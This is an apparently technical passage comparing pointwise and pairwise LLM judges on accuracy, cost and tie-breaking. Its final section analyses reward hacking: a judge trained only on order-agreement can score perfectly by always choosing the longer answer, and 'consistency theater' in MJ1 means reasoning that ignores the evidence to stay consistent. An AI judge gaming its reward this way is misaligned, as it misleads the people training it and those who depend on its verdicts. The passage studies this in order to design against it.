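The 8B pointwise judge has little advantage over the pairwise judge for a user who needs one choice between two answers on pairs like those in PPE Correctness. It needs two calls to be right about as often as the pairwise judge is in one call with the answers in random order.

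The pointwise judge has an advantage for someone who wants verdicts that cannot depend on order. It settles 90.6% of pairs, while the pairwise judge settles only about 61% if both orders must agree. But the pointwise judge also settles more pairs wrongly (36.8%, compared with about 21.5%), which matters if a person could review the unsettled pairs instead.

Pointwise scoring also takes fewer calls when there are many answers. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that ranking k answers takes k scores but up to k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. Four answers therefore need four scores or up to six comparisons, which doubles to twelve if every comparison runs in both orders.

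Repeated scoring can break ties. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the 8B pointwise judge from 53.8% to 60.7% on PPE Correctness, and the 70B judge from 65.0% to 74.8%. Breaking the ties at random would have brought them to 58.5% and 71.9%, so averaging added perhaps 2 to 3 points beyond that. The pairwise judges reached 61.9% and 73.7% in a single order with a majority vote over 32 runs, so neither format is clearly ahead.

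Without J1's training, a judge can lose much more accuracy by scoring each answer alone instead of comparing answers directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 reached 60.5% on 7,000 pairs by scoring and 80.6% by direct comparison, with half credit for ties. On pairs where its scores tied but the reference labels preferred one answer, direct comparison was 78.5% accurate. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, also found that models judged preferences better when they graded two answers side by side. But direct comparison did worse than scoring in the GPT-5 study's stricter test of choosing the best of four answers, which compared every pair and accounted for token use.

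### When the reward is agreement alone

A reward for agreement between the two orders can be computed without correct labels, but a judge that always picks the longer answer would earn the maximum, provided the lengths differ.

Training could even make some verdicts worse. Suppose a judge with no position preference is right on a pair with probability p in each run. Its two verdicts agree with probability

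p² + (1 − p)²,

which is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises on both sides. If p is 0.45, agreement is 50.5%. Moving towards the correct answer would first lower agreement, while moving towards the wrong one raises it all the way to 100%. Training on agreement alone therefore strengthens whichever answer the judge already favours. J1's reward, p² in this example, always rises with p.

Adding a correctness reward reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained a judge of answers with images, giving it a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and another 1 if it preferred the same answer after the two were swapped. They acknowledge that a model could earn the second reward through "consistency theater", producing coherent reasoning that ignores the images but still favors the same answer in both orders. They think this would be difficult but do not rule it out.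 Their training skips any pair that every original attempt gets wrong, so the model cannot earn a reward on those pairs just by being consistent.
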